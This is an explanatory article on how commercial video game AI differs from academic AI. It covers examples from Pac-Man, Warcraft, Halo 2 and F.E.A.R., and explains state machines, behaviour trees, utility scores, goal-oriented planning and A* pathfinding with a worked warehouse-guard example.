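# Game AI and academic AI: why video game opponents run on scripts and tricks, and what they have taught about machine intelligence

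## What game AI is, and how its aims differ from those of academic AI

Game AI is the part of a commercial video game that controls its characters and opponents, such as a guard who searches a corridor after hearing a noise, a rival army that attacks the player's base, or a shopkeeper who greets whoever walks in. Developers call any character the program controls a non-player character, or NPC. Despite its name, game AI is less closely related to the artificial intelligence taught in universities than a newcomer would expect. Alexander Nareyek, a researcher who also chaired a game developers' committee on AI standards, wrote in *ACM Queue* (2004) that game AI has "hardly anything to do" with the academic kind.

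Some of the confusion arises because people use "game AI" for three different activities. Studios write code to control the characters in games they plan to sell. Researchers build programs to win games such as chess, and judge them by how often they win and against whom. Researchers also use games to test machine intelligence in general, because games provide hard tasks that are easy to repeat and score. A program that can only play chess may play it extremely well and still reveal little about intelligence in general.

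Much of the research on winning and testing relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones the program was not built or trained for. *A panorama of artificial and computational intelligence in games* (2015), a survey from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, divides the field into ten areas, with separate entries for "games as AI benchmarks", "believable agents" and "AI in commercial games".

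Academic AI is research that aims to build programs that solve problems, learn or reason well, whether or not they entertain anyone. The field is broad, and some of its researchers study how to make characters seem alive. It differs most from game AI when the research aims at success in a task.

### Two definitions and two kinds of failure

Kevin Dill (2013) gives the definition of game AI that sets out this contrast most directly in *What is Game AI?*, the opening chapter of a handbook for professional game programmers. He starts from Wikipedia's definition of AI at the time, which was the study of intelligent agents, an agent being anything that senses its surroundings and chooses the actions that "maximize its chances of success". Russell and Norvig (1995) take a similar view in the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. They define a rational agent as one that does the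 right thing, and say that, as a first approximation, the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful. They add that somebody still has to decide how and when to measure success.

Dill defines game AI as creating the appearance of intelligence and a particular experience for the player, and leaves "true intelligence as it exists in human beings" to others. He compares this to the work of film animators, who speak of the illusion of life. Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon animal whose schemes to catch a fast-running bird always end in his own injury, is hopeless at maximising his chances of success but is a very good character. Dill prefers the word "experience" to "fun" because horror games aim to create fear, and other games aim for suspense, a story or a feeling of power.

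The two definitions differ on what counts as failure. By the textbook standard, an agent fails when it takes a worse action than it could have chosen, even if nobody is watching. By Dill's standard, a character fails whenever something it does, or neglects to do, reminds the player that it is only a program. He calls the worst cases "artificial stupidity", which includes walking into a wall, getting stuck in the scenery, and ignoring a player who is shooting at it. A guard who loses every fight but dives for cover in a plausible way meets Dill's standard but not the textbook's, if the guard's goal is to win fights. Conversely, a character may drop its plan for an excellent reason, and players will often mistake this for a faulty algorithm.

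In principle, the textbook definition seems to cover game AI too. It doesn't specify what counts as success, so success could mean that the player has the intended experience, and game AI would then be ordinary agent design with an unusual goal. Dill considers a version of this idea, in which developers write a numerical measure of the desired experience and let machine learning optimise for it. He sees a practical problem: a designer, who may not be a programmer, describes the experience in everyday language, and it is hard to see how anyone would write a function that measures "cool attitude".

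Another problem with the objection is that even if both fields could, at a stretch, use the same definition, their aims would still differ in whose goal counts. In the usual textbook case, an agent succeeds by achieving its own goal. A game character serves the designer's goal, and the designer often wants it to fail at its apparent goal, such as catching the player or holding a bridge.

Developers disagree about how deep the division goes. When the trade site Game Developer asked some of them in 2015, Dave Mark, who ran the AI sessions at the industry's main conference, said that much of the work was closer to "artificial behavior" than to artificial intelligence. Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, rejected the distinction, saying that games also have AI, but of an older type in which people write most of the behaviour by hand. They could both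 be right, since Mark was talking about purposes and Miikkulainen about techniques. The A* algorithm, a method for finding a short route across a map, came out of academic research, and Nareyek called it nearly the only research technique that games had adopted. A* can guide a delivery robot to its destination, but a game designer may use it to guide a castle guard who is meant to arrive slightly too late.

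### Four cases

*Pac-Man* (1980) is an arcade game in which the player steers a round yellow mouth through a maze, eating dots, while four ghosts give chase. Its designer, Toru Iwatani of the Japanese company Namco, said in a 1986 interview reproduced by MAMEWorld that he wanted each ghost to move differently, because four enemies following the player in single file would have been "tiresome and flat". The red ghost heads directly for Pac-Man. Another heads for a point a few dots in front of his mouth, so the two tend to close in from both sides, and the other two move more randomly. All four attack for a time, disperse, regroup and attack again, and the lulls become less marked as play goes on. Iwatani included the lulls because he thought constant attack discourages people.

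Youichiro Miyake, who has interviewed Japanese developers of the period and studied the surviving design documents, reports in *Researching AI Technologies Created in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s* that the ghosts surround the player while leaving one escape route open, and that a timetable in the game's control system determines when they attack and withdraw. If a ghost's goal is to catch Pac-Man, it is a poor agent by the textbook standard, because it breaks off chases that it is about to win, but it is close to ideal by Dill's standard. Looking back in a magazine article, Iwatani (2005) named artificial intelligence as the one area he would have liked to refine further. He wanted a system that would judge from a player's mistakes whether they were a beginner or an expert and adjust the ghosts to match, which for a beginner would have meant weaker ghosts.

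The textbook definition fits a chess program easily, because the goal is checkmate and the rules determine who has won. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, succeeded whether or not Kasparov enjoyed playing it. The same machine would make a bad product for most buyers. "Everybody hates to lose to Deep Blue," Dan Kline, who had worked on the life-simulation game *The Sims 4*, told an audience of game AI programmers in 2013, according to Game Developer. A chess game for the home therefore needs weaker levels, and choosing what mistakes the program should make at each level is a game AI problem, even if its method of searching for moves comes directly from academic research.

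An enemy designed to lose is harder to fit into the textbook picture. Dill tells a story about the original *Warcraft* (1994), a strategy game in which the player builds a base and raises an army. He says he confirmed it with Bob Fitch, Blizzard's AI lead for strategy games. In the game's prepared scenarios, the computer's side did not have to build, save or recruit. It waited a fixed time, then created attackers just out of sight of the player's units. It kept adding more until the player's defences were almost overwhelmed, then stopped, and the player defeated the survivors and won.

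The program could presumably have won every time, but it lost narrowly instead. This gave novices and experts alike a battle at the limit of their ability, which a conventional opponent of fixed strength could not have done. The trick works only on players who do not know about it. Dill says that players who find out feel patronised, and that the same code then gives them a poor battle rather than an epic one. Success in Dill's sense depends on what the audience believes, so it is harder to measure consistently than a win.

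A bot is a program that plays in place of a human, using the same moves. The word spread with *Quake* (1996), a first-person shooting game whose scripting language let players build computer opponents and companions and trade them over the web. Steven Woodcock, a programmer who led the AI discussions at the Game Developers Conference (GDC), described the practice in *Game AI: The State of the Industry* (1999). Developers had feared that play between humans would make computer opponents obsolete, but he reported that this fear faded because people sometimes have no time to play with anybody else.

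Programs were standing in for missing players before they were called bots. *Gambler Jiko Chushinha* (1987) was a computer version of mahjong, a tile game that normally needs four people, and its program chose moves using only the information a human player would have. Its developer, Yoichi Miyaji, told Miyake that he spent a year and a half on test games, adjusting the values that the program assigned to combinations of tiles. Both definitions apply to this kind of software, because a bot must play well enough to replace the missing person but not so well that it always wins, at least among friends of average ability. When researchers and developers met in 1999 to discuss what AI might do for games, their wish list included *Quake* bots of variable skill. The research programs that play chess or the strategy game *StarCraft* are also bots, but their makers can ignore whether the opponent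 enjoys the game.

### How two communities formed

Machines played board games long before video games existed. A device built in 1940 played Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, and regularly beat skilled opponents. In 1951 Christopher Strachey wrote a draughts program and Dietrich Prinz a chess program for the Ferranti Mark 1 computer at the University of Manchester. Arthur Samuel worked on a draughts program during the 1950s and early 1960s that eventually became strong enough to challenge a respectable amateur. Work of this kind led to Deep Blue, but it has remained somewhat separate from the study of video games. Yannakakis (2012) excludes board games from *Game AI Revisited* because, in his view, progress in them can only be algorithmic and directed at one particular aim in a constrained space.

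The first video games, such as *Spacewar!* (1962) and *Pong* (1972), didn't need AI because two people played against each other. Arcade games with computer-controlled enemies appeared in 1974, and the enemies moved in stored patterns. Designers soon used stored instructions in subtler ways. *Xevious* (1982), a Namco game about shooting down aircraft, worked through a list of enemies from weak to strong and moved back towards the weak end each time the player was defeated. Its designer, Masanobu Endo, was calling this a simple AI by 1987. Most of his contemporaries don't seem to have thought of their work as AI. In Miyake's interviews, they often say that they had no intention of developing AI and only wanted to make good games. What they learned probably stayed inside their companies, and almost none of it reached English-speaking developers.

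Programming opponents became a specialism during the 1990s. Woodcock polled the people who came to his GDC discussions, and the share whose projects had at least one programmer working only on AI rose from about 24 per cent in 1997 to 46 per cent in 1998 and 60 per cent in 1999. AI's share of processing time rose from 5 to 10 per cent between 1997 and 1998 and then stayed level. Because the respondents had chosen to attend a session on AI, the percentages are surely too high for the industry as a whole, but the direction is believable. Woodcock's explanation was commercial. Every buyer had come to expect impressive 3D graphics, and a capable computer opponent was one of the remaining ways for a game to stand out. By March 2001 the specialists were holding their fourth annual AI Programmers Dinner at the conference.

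University researchers were starting to take an interest in game AI at about the same time. A few attended the 1999 discussions, and two of them insisted that the industry was far ahead of academia at making AI that worked in practice. This astonished Woodcock and some of his colleagues, who had long thought of the university work as the "real" AI. The following week, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium at nearby Stanford with sessions on commercial games. Bryan Stout, who reported on it alongside Woodcock's article, suspected that many of the game programmers had flown home without knowing about it. Those who did attend discussed internships in both directions, a shared journal and cheap conference tickets for students.

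Relations later cooled. Yannakakis, an academic himself, recalls that nearly every meeting between researchers and developers ended with the conclusion that somebody ought to bridge the gap between them. Researchers complained that studios would not try sophisticated techniques such as neural networks, while developers complained that researchers did not understand the problems of producing a real game. Yannakakis largely sides with the developers about the early years, when academics tended to test their methods in simple projects that would not scale up and had little commercial value. Studios also kept their distance because of concerns about cost, testing and creative control.

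By 2012 researchers had several conferences of their own, including the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games, Foundations of Digital Games, and Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment. Developers took part in some of them, and in 2015 Alex Champandard, who had worked on both sides, told Game Developer that the two fields were converging. But developers still meet separately at GDC. *Game AI Roundtable Day 1* (GDC, 2026) opened a series of three discussions in San Francisco in March, and later that week *Game AI Fireside Chat with Damian Isla and Jeff Orkin* (GDC, 2026) celebrated more than twenty years of behaviour trees and automated planning, two methods for choosing a character's next action.

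## Scripted decisions: how a game character chooses what to do

A game may redraw the screen thirty or more times a second, and before each redraw the program has to decide what every character does. In most commercial games this behaviour is scripted, meaning that a developer wrote the rules by hand instead of having a program learn them from data or practice. Developers mostly use finite-state machines, behaviour trees, utility systems and planners. These methods are easiest to compare on a single character, in this case a warehouse guard who can patrol, chase the player, shoot, reload and flee.

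### The guard as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is a set of behaviours, called states, with written conditions for switching between them. Only one state is active at a time. The guard can be drawn as five boxes, one for each state, with arrows for the switches between them. O'Reilly's *Finite State Machines*, a programming textbook chapter, uses the ghosts in *Pac-Man* as its example. A ghost may switch from chasing to evading when the player eats a power pill.

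At each step the program runs the active state and tests only the conditions on the arrows that lead out of it. While the guard is shooting, the program tests whether his magazine is empty, whether the player has moved out of range, and whether his health has fallen below a quarter. If one of these is true, it switches to the matching state. This takes almost no computing time.

The developer has to write the five behaviours and every arrow. A sensible guard needs about twelve arrows. Patrolling leads to chasing or shooting, depending on how far away the player is. Chasing leads to shooting, or back to patrolling if the guard loses the player. Shooting leads to chasing or reloading, and reloading leads to shooting or chasing. Chasing, shooting and reloading can each also lead to fleeing, which leads back to patrolling. The guard's quality depends more on these arrows than on the behaviours,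 though *Utility-based AI for Games* criticises most tutorials for concentrating on the behaviours.

Each of n states could lead to any of the n − 1 others, so a machine can have up to n(n − 1) transitions. Five states allow 5 × 4 = 20, and twenty allow 20 × 19 = 380. *Hierarchical Finite State Machine (HFSM) & Behavior Tree (BT)*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Chang and Zhu, gives the maximum as n × n, which also counts transitions from a state back to itself. This growth is quadratic, though game programmers sometimes call it exponential. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the possible transitions, whereas exponential growth would multiply them by a fixed factor with each added state and make twenty states unmanageable.

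Developers don't draw all 380 arrows, but they do have to consider them. If the guard gets a sixth state for taking cover, there are ten new possible arrows, and the developer must decide which ones the guard needs and check that they don't interfere with the old ones. Ubisoft had this problem on a large scale. Girard (2021), in *AI action planning on Assassin's Creed Odyssey and Immortals Fenyx Rising*, recalls that by 2015 a handful of huge state machines controlled the characters in the *Assassin's Creed* series. New behaviours kept causing side effects in other states, and it had become hard to tell which type of enemy could enter which state.

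Grouping related states reduces the number of transitions a character needs. If chasing, shooting and reloading sit inside a larger state called combat, one transition from combat to fleeing replaces three. Programmers call the result a hierarchical state machine.

### The same guard as a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree takes the grouping further and does away with the arrows. It is a hierarchy of tasks, which the program checks from the top in a fixed order to choose what the character does next. The guard's tree might look like this:

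1. If his health is low, flee.
2. If he knows where the player is:
   - if the magazine is empty, reload;
   - if the player is in range, shoot;
   - otherwise, chase.
3. Otherwise, patrol.

*A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a list works. The program sends a signal called a tick into the top of the tree at regular intervals. Every part that receives the tick returns success, failure, or running, which means that the task has started but not finished. The tips of the branches are actions and conditions, and the joints above them are mostly sequences and fallbacks. A sequence works through its children in order and stops if one fails, so "if his health is low, flee" is a sequence of one condition and one action. A fallback tries its children in order until one doesn't fail, and the numbered list as a whole is a fallback.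 A third kind of joint, the parallel, ticks all its children at once and succeeds if enough of them do.

Suppose the guard is healthy, has seen the player and has an empty magazine. The tick goes to line 1, where the health condition fails, so the fallback moves on to line 2. The guard knows where the player is and the magazine is empty, so he starts to reload, and that action returns "running". The tick never reaches shooting, chasing or patrolling. A moment later, the next tick starts from the top. If the player has badly wounded the guard in the meantime, the health condition succeeds, and he stops reloading and runs away.

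This interruption happens in the tree because fleeing comes first in the list, whereas the state machine needed a separate arrow from reloading to fleeing. The developer writes the actions, the conditions and the order, and can usually add a new behaviour, such as taking cover, in one place. But the program does more work at each step, because it keeps testing conditions that a state machine would ignore.

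The repeated testing can also go wrong. Iovino and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a series of waypoints. Suppose the guard patrols between such points, and a point counts as reached when he is within a metre of it. He reaches the first point and sets off for the second, but once he is more than a metre from the first, the next tick sends him back. The usual fix is a special sequence that records which children have already succeeded and skips them.

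A tree and a state machine can give the guard the same overall behaviour, and researchers have shown how to build each so that it behaves like the other. The tree is easier for people to read and change. Iovino and colleagues compare the arrows of a state machine to GOTO, a programming command that modern languages have largely abandoned, which jumps straight to another part of the program. A tree works more like a function call, which hands over control and gets it back with a result.

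### The same guard with scores

The tree's guard is rather rigid. He reloads only when the magazine is empty and shoots whenever the player is in range. A person would weigh reloading against shooting. A utility system imitates this by scoring each possible action and picking the one with the highest score, or one of the highest for variety.

To see how this works, let d be the player's distance divided by 40 metres, a the fraction of the guard's twelve rounds that remain, and h the fraction of his health that remains. A developer might write these formulas:

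- patrol = 0.1
- chase = d²
- shoot = 1 − d, or 0 if the magazine is empty
- reload = (1 − a)²
- flee = 1 − h

Chasing, shooting and fleeing score zero if the guard doesn't know where the player is. In each of these situations he has three rounds left:

| Situation | Patrol | Chase | Shoot | Reload | Flee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player at 10 m, health 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.20 | Shoot |
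| Player at 20 m, health 80% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.20 | Reload |
| Player at 10 m, health 20% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.80 | Flee |

At 10 metres the guard keeps firing until he has one round left, when the score for reloading rises to 0.84. At 20 metres he reloads with three left. He reloads sooner when the player is further away because of where the formulas for firing and reloading cross, without a separate rule for it. The program computes all five scores at every step, and the developer writes five formulas without drawing arrows or setting an order of priority.

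Chasing and shooting score the same when the player is about 24.7 metres away, so a player who moves back and forth across that distance makes the guard switch repeatedly between the two. The common remedy is to add a bonus to the score of whatever the character is already doing. With a bonus of 0.1, a chasing guard starts to shoot when the player comes within about 22.9 metres, and a shooting guard starts to chase when the player moves beyond about 26.5 metres. Between those distances, he keeps doing whatever he was already doing.

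A greater problem appears as the list of actions grows. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, argues that adjusting scores to get a particular set of priorities is feasible with two or three choices and almost impossible with twenty or more. Twenty actions need only twenty formulas, but they form 190 pairs, and changing one formula can alter which action scores higher in nineteen of them.

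### How *Halo 2* organised about fifty behaviours

Damian Isla was the AI programmer on *Halo 2* (2004), a first-person shooter in which the player fights alien soldiers with help from human marines. The core structure of the game's AI contained about fifty behaviours. Isla called it a hierarchical state machine or a behaviour tree, but strictly speaking it was neither, because the same behaviour could belong to several branches.

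Some branches had ten to twenty children competing to run, and Isla thought scores became unmanageable at that point. He replaced the score with a yes-or-no test of whether a behaviour was relevant at that moment. Most parents then ran the first relevant child on a priority list, and a child higher up could interrupt it later. He liked this because it resembles how people solve problems. They think of the best thing to do, then the second best, and switch back if a better option opens up. Other parents ran their children in sequence, chose at random among the relevant ones, or never repeated a choice.

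A fixed list can't handle priorities that change. A marine should normally prefer fighting to climbing into a nearby vehicle, but if the player is already in the vehicle, he should get in. Isla's solution was the impulse, a small trigger that sits in the list and points to a behaviour somewhere else. The marine's list has three entries:

1. The player is in a vehicle (an impulse that points to "enter vehicle").
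2. Fight.
3. Enter vehicle.

"Enter vehicle" now ranks above fighting in one circumstance and below it in all others, and anyone who reads the list can see why.

The program handled rare events differently. Some characters fled when their leader died, but checking for a death thirty times a second would have wasted processing time. Instead, when a leader died, the program added a flee impulse to the tree for a second or two. The tree gave more important behaviours priority over this impulse. If the program had ordered characters to run directly, a marine who was halfway into the player's vehicle might have jumped out again.

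Isla used the same structure to make characters behave differently. Grunts, the cowardly aliens, had extra impulses to retreat, and marines had extra behaviours for coordinating with each other. Level designers could also assign a style, a list of allowed and forbidden behaviours. A defensive style ruled out charging and searching, and an aggressive one ruled out self-preservation. A badly chosen style could leave a character with no allowed behaviour, so the designers picked from a small library that the lead designer and the AI programmer had approved.

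The hierarchy kept decisions manageable, but the team still had many settings to maintain. Isla counted about three adjustable numbers for each of 115 behaviours and 30 types of character, or about 10,350 in total. The team dealt with this by letting a character inherit its settings from a parent. The file for a white elite, a tougher version of the ordinary red alien, contained only the numbers that differed from the red one's.

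### The planner in *F.E.A.R.*

State machines, trees and scores all tell the guard when to act. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal, so the developer describes what each action requires and what it changes, and the search finds the order. For the guard, the description could be as short as this:

| Action | Requires | Brings about |
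|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Weapon loaded, player in range | Player dead |
| Reload | Nothing | Weapon loaded |
| Chase | Nothing | Player in range |
| Flee | Nothing | Guard safe |
| Patrol | Nothing | Area patrolled |

Suppose a guard's goal is "player dead", but the guard's magazine is empty and the player is out of range. The search works backwards from the goal. Only shooting kills the player, so shooting goes at the end of the plan. Shooting requires a loaded weapon, so the search adds reloading. It also requires the player to be in range, so the search adds chasing. Every requirement is now covered, and the guard's plan is to reload, chase and then shoot. The developer never wrote a rule telling the guard to reload when the magazine is empty.

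The best-known planner in games controlled the soldiers of *F.E.A.R.* (2005), a first-person shooter from Monolith Productions. Its programmer, Jeff Orkin, called the method goal-oriented action planning, or GOAP. His paper *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* gives an example of planning backwards from the goal. Attacking requires a loaded weapon, loading requires the weapon to be in the character's hands, and drawing the weapon puts it there. The plan is therefore to draw, load and attack. Orkin recommends searching backwards because a forward search has to try sequences blindly and might take a long time to discover, for example, that a character must switch on a generator before he can fire a mounted laser.

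Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* uses the route-finding algorithm A* to choose a plan when several would work. A* searches through possible states of the world instead of places on a map, and each step from one state to the next is an action. Each action has a numerical weight. A* adds the weights of the actions so far to an estimate of what is left, which is the number of facts that still need to change, and favors the plans with the lowest totals.

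A soldier with a loaded gun can attack from where he stands, or he can go to cover and attack from there. If every action cost 1, the search would choose the plain attack, with a total of 1 against 2. Orkin wanted the soldiers to look intelligent by taking cover first, so he raised the cost of the plain attack to 5. The totals became 5 and 2, and the soldiers fired from cover if they could. With an empty magazine, both plans also need a reload at the usual cost of 1, which makes the totals 6 and 3. The search is automatic, but it chooses cover because of the costs Orkin set.

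When a character senses a significant change, the program works out which of the character's goals matters most. It searches for a new plan only if that goal is different from before. The search has to finish before the game draws its next frame, so slow calculations, such as finding good hiding places, run separately a few times a second and store their results in the character's memory.

*F.E.A.R.* still had a finite-state machine, but Orkin (2006) explains in *Three States and a Plan* that it had only three states. "Goto" moved the character to a destination, "Animate" played an animation, and "UseSmartObject" played an animation that an object in the game specified. A character reloaded in "Animate" and fled in "Goto". Orkin points out that characters in a shooting game only move around and play animations, and that the tricky part is deciding when to switch between the two. In *F.E.A.R.*,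 the planner made that decision instead of the state machine.

He had learned the value of this on his previous game, *No One Lives Forever 2* (2002), whose characters had about 25 goals, each with its own small state machine. Only the "work" goal recorded that a character was sitting at a desk, so a character shot there finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor. In *F.E.A.R.*, goals and actions share a memory, so the program can choose a death animation that suits a seated character.

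Separating goals from actions also made it easy to vary the characters, which mattered to a team with one AI programmer. Orkin shows this by giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks his patrol and opens fire when he sees the player. The assassin sneaks around under a cloaking device, clings to a wall and then lunges. The rat has no action that can kill, so its search for a way to kill the enemy fails and it keeps patrolling. Orkin says state machines, the older method, could have produced each behaviour in the game, but the combinations had become unmanageable.

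### What *F.E.A.R.* took from STRIPS

The idea behind the planner in *F.E.A.R.* was about thirty-five years old. *Beyond Compartmentalized Actions* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) traces it to STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planning program for Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved among walls and blocks in a laboratory. Like STRIPS, *F.E.A.R.* describes the world as a set of facts, gives actions preconditions and effects, and searches backwards from a goal.

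Orkin made four changes to STRIPS. He added the costs and dropped the separate lists of facts an action deletes and facts it adds. STRIPS needs both lists because nothing in formal logic stops a person from being hungry and not hungry at once, so a plan to order pizza has to delete the first fact before adding the second. *F.E.A.R.* stored the facts in an array with one slot for each, so a new value replaced the old one. The other two changes used ordinary program code for things that symbols represented badly. Code could check on demand whether a safe escape route existed, and it could carry out an action over several seconds, whereas the symbols treated every effect as instant.

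As a result, the soldiers planned with a much smaller model of the world than logic allows. Orkin's published lists contain 17 kinds of fact and 36 actions. A soldier might face several enemies and carry several guns, but he could plan with only one of each, and other parts of the program chose which. The team tried richer logical expressions in a prototype but dropped them because they were too slow.

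Because the world of *F.E.A.R.* is small, its characters can make a new plan whenever something goes wrong. STRIPS's developers had thought that replanning after every step would solve many of Shakey's problems but take too much computation. *F.E.A.R.* comes close to replanning that often. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier heads for an office to attack the player, who slams the door and leans against it. The soldier kicks the door, but it stays shut. The program records that the door is blocked, finds another route, and sends him round the side and through the window.

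Some results surprised the developers. For example, soldiers too far from a grenade to be in danger turned their heads to watch it land. The escape actions were invalid at that distance, and the best remaining action was one Orkin had written for reacting to noises.

Wardrip-Fruin argues that frequent replanning works here because the plans are short and the world is simple, and that it would fail in everyday life. He adds in a comment that Orkin's conference slides give an enemy's expected lifespan as 12.23 seconds. In that time, the player probably won't notice that a soldier keeps changing plans.

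After its trouble with state machines, Ubisoft adopted Orkin's planning method for *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* and then for *Immortals Fenyx Rising*. Girard says the gain in modularity alone would have justified the change. But his team had assumed that a character should always choose the best action, and an enemy who always chooses the best sword stroke keeps repeating it, which makes him look broken or stupid to the player.

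For *Odyssey*, Ubisoft's team added a random amount to the costs. This worked only because the program calculated each cost once, at the start of the search. *Immortals* recalculated costs during the search, so the same action could have different costs in different branches, which made comparing them unreliable. The team then tied an action's cost to how recently the character had used it, which gave much better variety. Ubisoft also kept a little of the old design by having the planner consider only the actions that belonged to the character's current state (investigating, searching or fighting).

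### Behaviour trees in robotics

Behaviour trees spread from games to robotics, whereas planning had come into games from a robot laboratory. In their survey, Iovino and colleagues credit game programmers with the idea, but can't say who had it first because much of the early discussion took place in blog posts and conference talks. They name Isla's work as a milestone, along with that of Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern. Robotics researchers later took up the idea in two independent papers. By April 2020 the survey had found 166 papers on behaviour trees in games, combat simulators and robots, including robot arms, ground vehicles, aircraft and underwater craft.

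The people who developed these methods for games had already learned a good deal from universities. Isla had studied artificial creatures at the MIT Media Lab before he joined the makers of *Halo 2*. Orkin modelled the architecture of his soldiers on a system from the same research group, described in a paper that Isla co-wrote.

Robots need behavior trees for much the same reason as game guards. A robot carrying something across a room has to drop the task if a fire alarm sounds or a person steps into its path, and a tree allows this without a separate arrow from every task. Early trees couldn't do this because they had no "running" result, so an agent had to finish one task before considering another. A critic at the time called this their main drawback. Iovino and colleagues find it ironic that people now list quick reactions among the chief advantages of trees.

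Researchers added methods that games had seldom needed. They used control theory to work out which starting conditions lead a tree to its goal, and whether it will avoid dangerous conditions. One group showed how to insert a learned component that might be unreliable and still guarantee some safety for the whole tree. Others had the program record how often each action succeeded and reorder the fallbacks to match. Proofs are worth the effort because a heavy robot arm may injure someone if it makes a mistake, whereas a game studio can test a guard and accept an occasional blunder.

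Behaviour trees have also shown limits in robotics. For *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies, then checked their conclusions by consulting the researchers who wrote the studies, running a questionnaire and interviewing experts. They found that ordinary behaviour trees are not enough when a robot has to reason about uncertainty, learn, reinterpret its mission or restructure its own behaviour while it works. In an ordinary tree, the developer must write each response in advance. Researchers have tried generating trees automatically, evolving them, repairing them and adding new kinds of joint, but Rostamnia and colleagues conclude that no single approach solves the whole problem. A game developer has an easier task, because the company that writes the tree also decides what can happen in the warehouse.

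### What studios use in 2025 and 2026

All four methods are still in use, often together. The first AI roundtable at GDC in March 2026 listed behaviour trees and utility systems among the techniques of "current mainstream game AI", and the organisers kept machine learning for the third day. The programme shows what developers want to discuss rather than how many games use each method, but it is good evidence that hand-written decisions are still normal.

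Planners are less popular. GDC's *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*, the description of a talk given ten years after *F.E.A.R.*, mentions the method's "ups and downs", though Monolith was still using it in *Shadow of Mordor* and Crystal Dynamics used it in its *Tomb Raider* games. More recently, according to GDC's *Game Artificial Intelligence (AI) Summit*, the developers of the role-playing game *Kingdom Come: Deliverance II* (2025) combined Orkin's kind of planning with "MBTs", which usually stands for modular behaviour trees. Smrcek (2026) reports in *Supporting Thousands of NPCs* that the game's map has nearly 2,400 characters, all of whom follow daily routines even when the player is far away.

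Other studios mix the methods more freely. Epic Games' *Designing and Implementing Your Game's AI Architecture in Unreal Engine* (2024) announces a talk by 11 bit studios on a stealth game that combines behaviour trees, state machines, utility scores and rules. Unreal Engine, Epic's widely used toolkit, offers both ordinary behaviour trees and a hybrid called StateTree. Epic Games' *Behavior Tree in Unreal Engine Overview* illustrates behaviour trees with a character much like our guard, who switches between patrolling and chasing.

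Epic Games' *Overview of State Tree in Unreal Engine* explains that a StateTree picks a state by searching down from the top, as a behaviour tree does, but stays in that state until a transition written by the developer starts a new search. The guard's chasing, shooting and reloading could sit under one combat state, with a single transition to fleeing that covers all three. The developer can group behaviours as in a behaviour tree without testing every condition at every tick, and needs fewer transitions than in the old state machine.

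Some of these games use machine learning for movement, which is a separate problem from choosing whether to chase or flee. *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026), a GDC talk by the machine-learning research lead at Embark Studios, covered how the enemies in *ARC Raiders* move their bodies.

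## Small worlds: how designers make the problem easier

State machines, trees, scores and planners all work from facts such as "the player is in range" or "the door is blocked", which a game program can look up. A robot has to establish them first. To get through a door, it must pick the door out of a camera image, find the handle, work out which way the door opens, and notice if it is locked. In a game, a developer has already done this work. *Jefferson TDR* (Doornbos, 1997), an internal design document for the household game *The Sims* (2000), lists twelve object types, including "door". Each door's data also includes the number of a routine to run when someone needs to walk through it, so a character never has to recognise a door or find out how it works.

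Game developers control the world their AI acts in, so they can change a problem instead of solving it. This probably saves more work than anything else in game AI. If guards keep getting stuck on a narrow staircase, the studio can widen it, whereas a company that sells household robots has to accept its customers' stairs.

### Waypoints, A* and navigation meshes

Finding a way across a warehouse is hard if a guard can step anywhere. Developers make it easier by marking a limited number of waypoints, places where a character can stand, and connecting those he can walk between. Two neighbouring rooms might have one waypoint each, connected through the doorway. The guard then only needs to find the shortest route through a small network.

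Games usually find routes with A*. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael set out the method in 1968, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, for the project that built Shakey, the laboratory robot. By 2000 it was standard in games. Woodcock wrote in a report on that year's Game Developers Conference that every developer in the discussions who had needed to find routes had used some form of A*.

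The algorithm gives each waypoint n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The straight-line distance is a common estimate because it is quick to calculate and never longer than the real walk. The program keeps an open list of waypoints it has found a route to but hasn't yet examined, and a closed list of those it has examined.

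Suppose the guard is at the warehouse gate and wants to reach the office, which is 24 metres away behind a wall. From the gate he can walk to an aisle, a ramp or the yard. The ramp leads to the office in another 15 metres. The aisle also leads there, but the path bends round some crates and takes 20 metres. After the program has examined the gate, the open list looks like this:

| Waypoint | g (metres walked) | h (straight line to office) | f |
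|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Ramp | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Yard | 10 | 34 | 44 |

The aisle has the lowest f, so the program examines it first. The office is 20 metres further on, so it joins the open list with g = 33, h = 0 and f = 33. But the ramp's f is only 30, which means a shorter route might still exist. The program examines the ramp, finds that the office is 15 metres from there, and lowers the office's f to 30. The office now has the lowest f on the list, so the program takes it off and stops without ever examining the yard. It then traces the route backwards from the office to the ramp to the gate.

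The search should end only when the program takes the destination off the open list, a rule that is easy to get wrong. In the ACM Queue description, the search ends when the destination joins the list, which in this case would send the guard past the crates on the 33-metre route.

The estimate must also never be too high. If h for the ramp were 20 instead of 15, the ramp's score would be 35, and the program would settle for 33. An estimate of zero everywhere is safe, and turns A* into an older method that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. But the program would then examine the yard first, because it is the nearest waypoint, though it lies in the wrong direction. On a large map, the estimate avoids much of this wasted work.

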